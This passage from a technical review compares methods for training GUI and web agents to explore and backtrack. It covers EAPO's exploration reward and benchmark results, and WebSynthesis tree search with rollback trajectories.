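$$R_{\text{explore}} = \max\Big\{\,q(e_{t-1}, m_{t-1} \mid s_t),\ \ \gamma^2\, q(e_{t-1}, [m_{t-1}, s_{t+1}] \mid s_t)\Big\}$$

where $q$ is a learned score for how typical a set of notes is of attempts that go on to succeed from state $s_t$. The left term scores the notes as they stand, and the right term scores them with the next screen $s_{t+1}$ added. The discount $\gamma^2$ covers two steps, one to look and one to use what the agent saw.

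Suppose $\gamma = 0.9$, an empty memory scores 0.3, and a memory that rules out File scores 0.5. The look is worth $0.81 \times 0.5 = 0.405$, which is more than 0.3, so it earns extra credit even though it found nothing. Once the memory contains the right menu and scores 0.9, another look can't raise the reward if 1 is the highest possible score, because it would be worth at most 0.81. Knowing which attempts succeeded therefore helps to value a wrong guess, whereas HSL's labeler would use the same knowledge to mask it.

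The agent also practices going back, by imitating a teacher's actions that returned a program to its previous screen. EAPO then modifies GRPO to compare only actions taken on the same screen after the same number of earlier visits. Otherwise, an agent's first look at the closed menus would be compared with the final click it made once it knew the answer, and exploring would look unproductive.

The results below are success rates for 8-billion-parameter models. LAMER is a rival method that trains agents to learn from several attempts at the same task.

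| Training | ALFWorld | WebShop | AndroidWorld | OSWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 46.13 | 38.57 | 55.48 | 40.36 |
| LAMER | 61.26 | 47.74 | 60.98 | 55.60 |
| EAPO | 76.02 | 65.58 | 82.05 | 64.29 |

The baselines may be a little weak. In the next-screenshot experiments, another 8-billion-parameter model reached 61.35% on AndroidWorld with GRPO. Slightly weak baselines wouldn't explain a lead of more than 20 points over both methods.

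Telling an agent to explore doesn't have this effect. When Hua and colleagues gave that instruction to agents from four other training methods, at three sizes each, the AndroidWorld score fell in 8 of the 12 cases. The ablations also suggest that the agent has to learn when to look. Performance dropped in every environment when they removed the exploration reward. When they removed the grouping by visits, exploration first increased and then collapsed, and success collapsed with it. They didn't test the agent without the practice in going back, so we don't know how much that practice contributed to the gain.

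With the full method, the rate at which agents returned to earlier screens rose at first and then leveled off, which is consistent with learning to search selectively. Agents trained on AndroidWorld's phone apps could also reportedly use the skill on OSWorld's desktop programs. This transfer is better evidence of search than another score on familiar apps, though it doesn't show how often an agent recovers from a wrong first guess.

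Hua and colleagues report a training overhead of about 30% in one part of their paper and under 15% in another. At test time, the agent takes up to 10 more steps on average. They call this increase modest, but the web runs kept in Explorer averaged only 7.7 steps. Exploring by trial also depends on the agent being able to undo its actions, which it can't do after sending an email.

### Keeping the abandoned branches

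A tree search tries several actions from the same page, so it produces wrong guesses in bulk. Gao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *WebSynthesis*, run one inside a model that predicts what a website would show after each click. An agent proposes at least three actions from a page, the website model predicts the resulting pages, and GPT-4 scores them. The search then expands the branch $C$ with the highest value of

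$$U_C = v_C + \epsilon\sqrt{\frac{\ln n_P}{n_C}}$$

where $v_C$ is the branch's average score, $n_C$ is the number of visits to it, $n_P$ is the number of visits to its parent page, and $\epsilon$ sets how strongly the search favors neglected branches. If the search reaches the same address twice, it reuses the stored page, so a menu doesn't change its contents between visits.

A successful path traced back through the tree contains no wrong turns, so training on such paths alone would repeat the problem with direct hits. Gao and colleagues therefore also store rollback trajectories, which start on a page from a failed branch, return to the parent page with a "go back" action and continue along the successful branch. GPT-4 writes the reason for going back.

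The student trains on abandoned branches, but in simplified form. In the training examples, the agent always turns back after one wrong step, and its next choice is always right. GPT-4 also writes the reason for turning back after the search has already marked the branch as a failure. This is harmless if the page visibly lacks what the user wanted, but if the page looks promising and the trouble came three clicks later, the student learns to give up on it for no visible reason.

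The scores fit a test of 134 WebArena tasks:

| Training data | Tasks solved (%) | Number of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Rollbacks only | 1.49 | 2 |
| Successful paths only | 5.97 | 8 |
| Both | 9.70 | 13 |
| Both, after practice in reading pages | 14.93 | 20 |

Gao and colleagues report that the agent trained only on rollbacks went back too early and stopped exploring. Adding rollbacks to the successful paths helped the agent complete five more tasks, but that gain could be due to chance or to the extra data. Practice in reading pages added another seven tasks. With the same practice, a model trained on OS-Genesis data also scored 14.93%, but it used 7,400 trajectories, while *WebSynthesis* used about 4,000 training samples.

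Once the website model exists, the search makes no clicks on real websites, but the student trains on pages that may never have existed. It could learn a false layout from them and still learn to go back when it reaches a wrong page.

### What the student gets to see

| Method | Wrong guesses | Returns | Reasons for returning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CuES | its own, during training | when it makes them | none supplied |
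| *WebSailor* | the solver's | yes, as new searches | rewritten with each action's result in view |
| GCSL-NF | its own, marked as misses | only by chance | none |
| Hindsight Task Relabelling | its own | yes, as it looks elsewhere | none in words |
| EAPO | its own, with credit for useful ones | yes, after separate practice | its own notes |
| *WebSynthesis* | one step deep, on simulated pages | yes, always at once | written after the branch failed |

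EAPO is the most comprehensive. Its agent writes notes such as "Soft Wrap isn't under File" after opening the File menu, and both the reward and the next input depend on them. *WebSynthesis* shows the student a wrong page along with the reason for leaving it, whereas EvoCUA's recovery runs may not include both.

Reinforcement learning produces wrong guesses without anyone writing them, but only where an agent can restart and retry a task thousands of times. A builder with a fixed dataset could approximate this by pairing backward-written tasks with a solver's complete runs, as *WebSailor* does, and keeping the thoughts the solver wrote before each result. *Stream of Search* did something similar for arithmetic. For websites, the main obstacle is length, because each wrong menu adds another screen to an input that barely fits in many of these student models' context windows.
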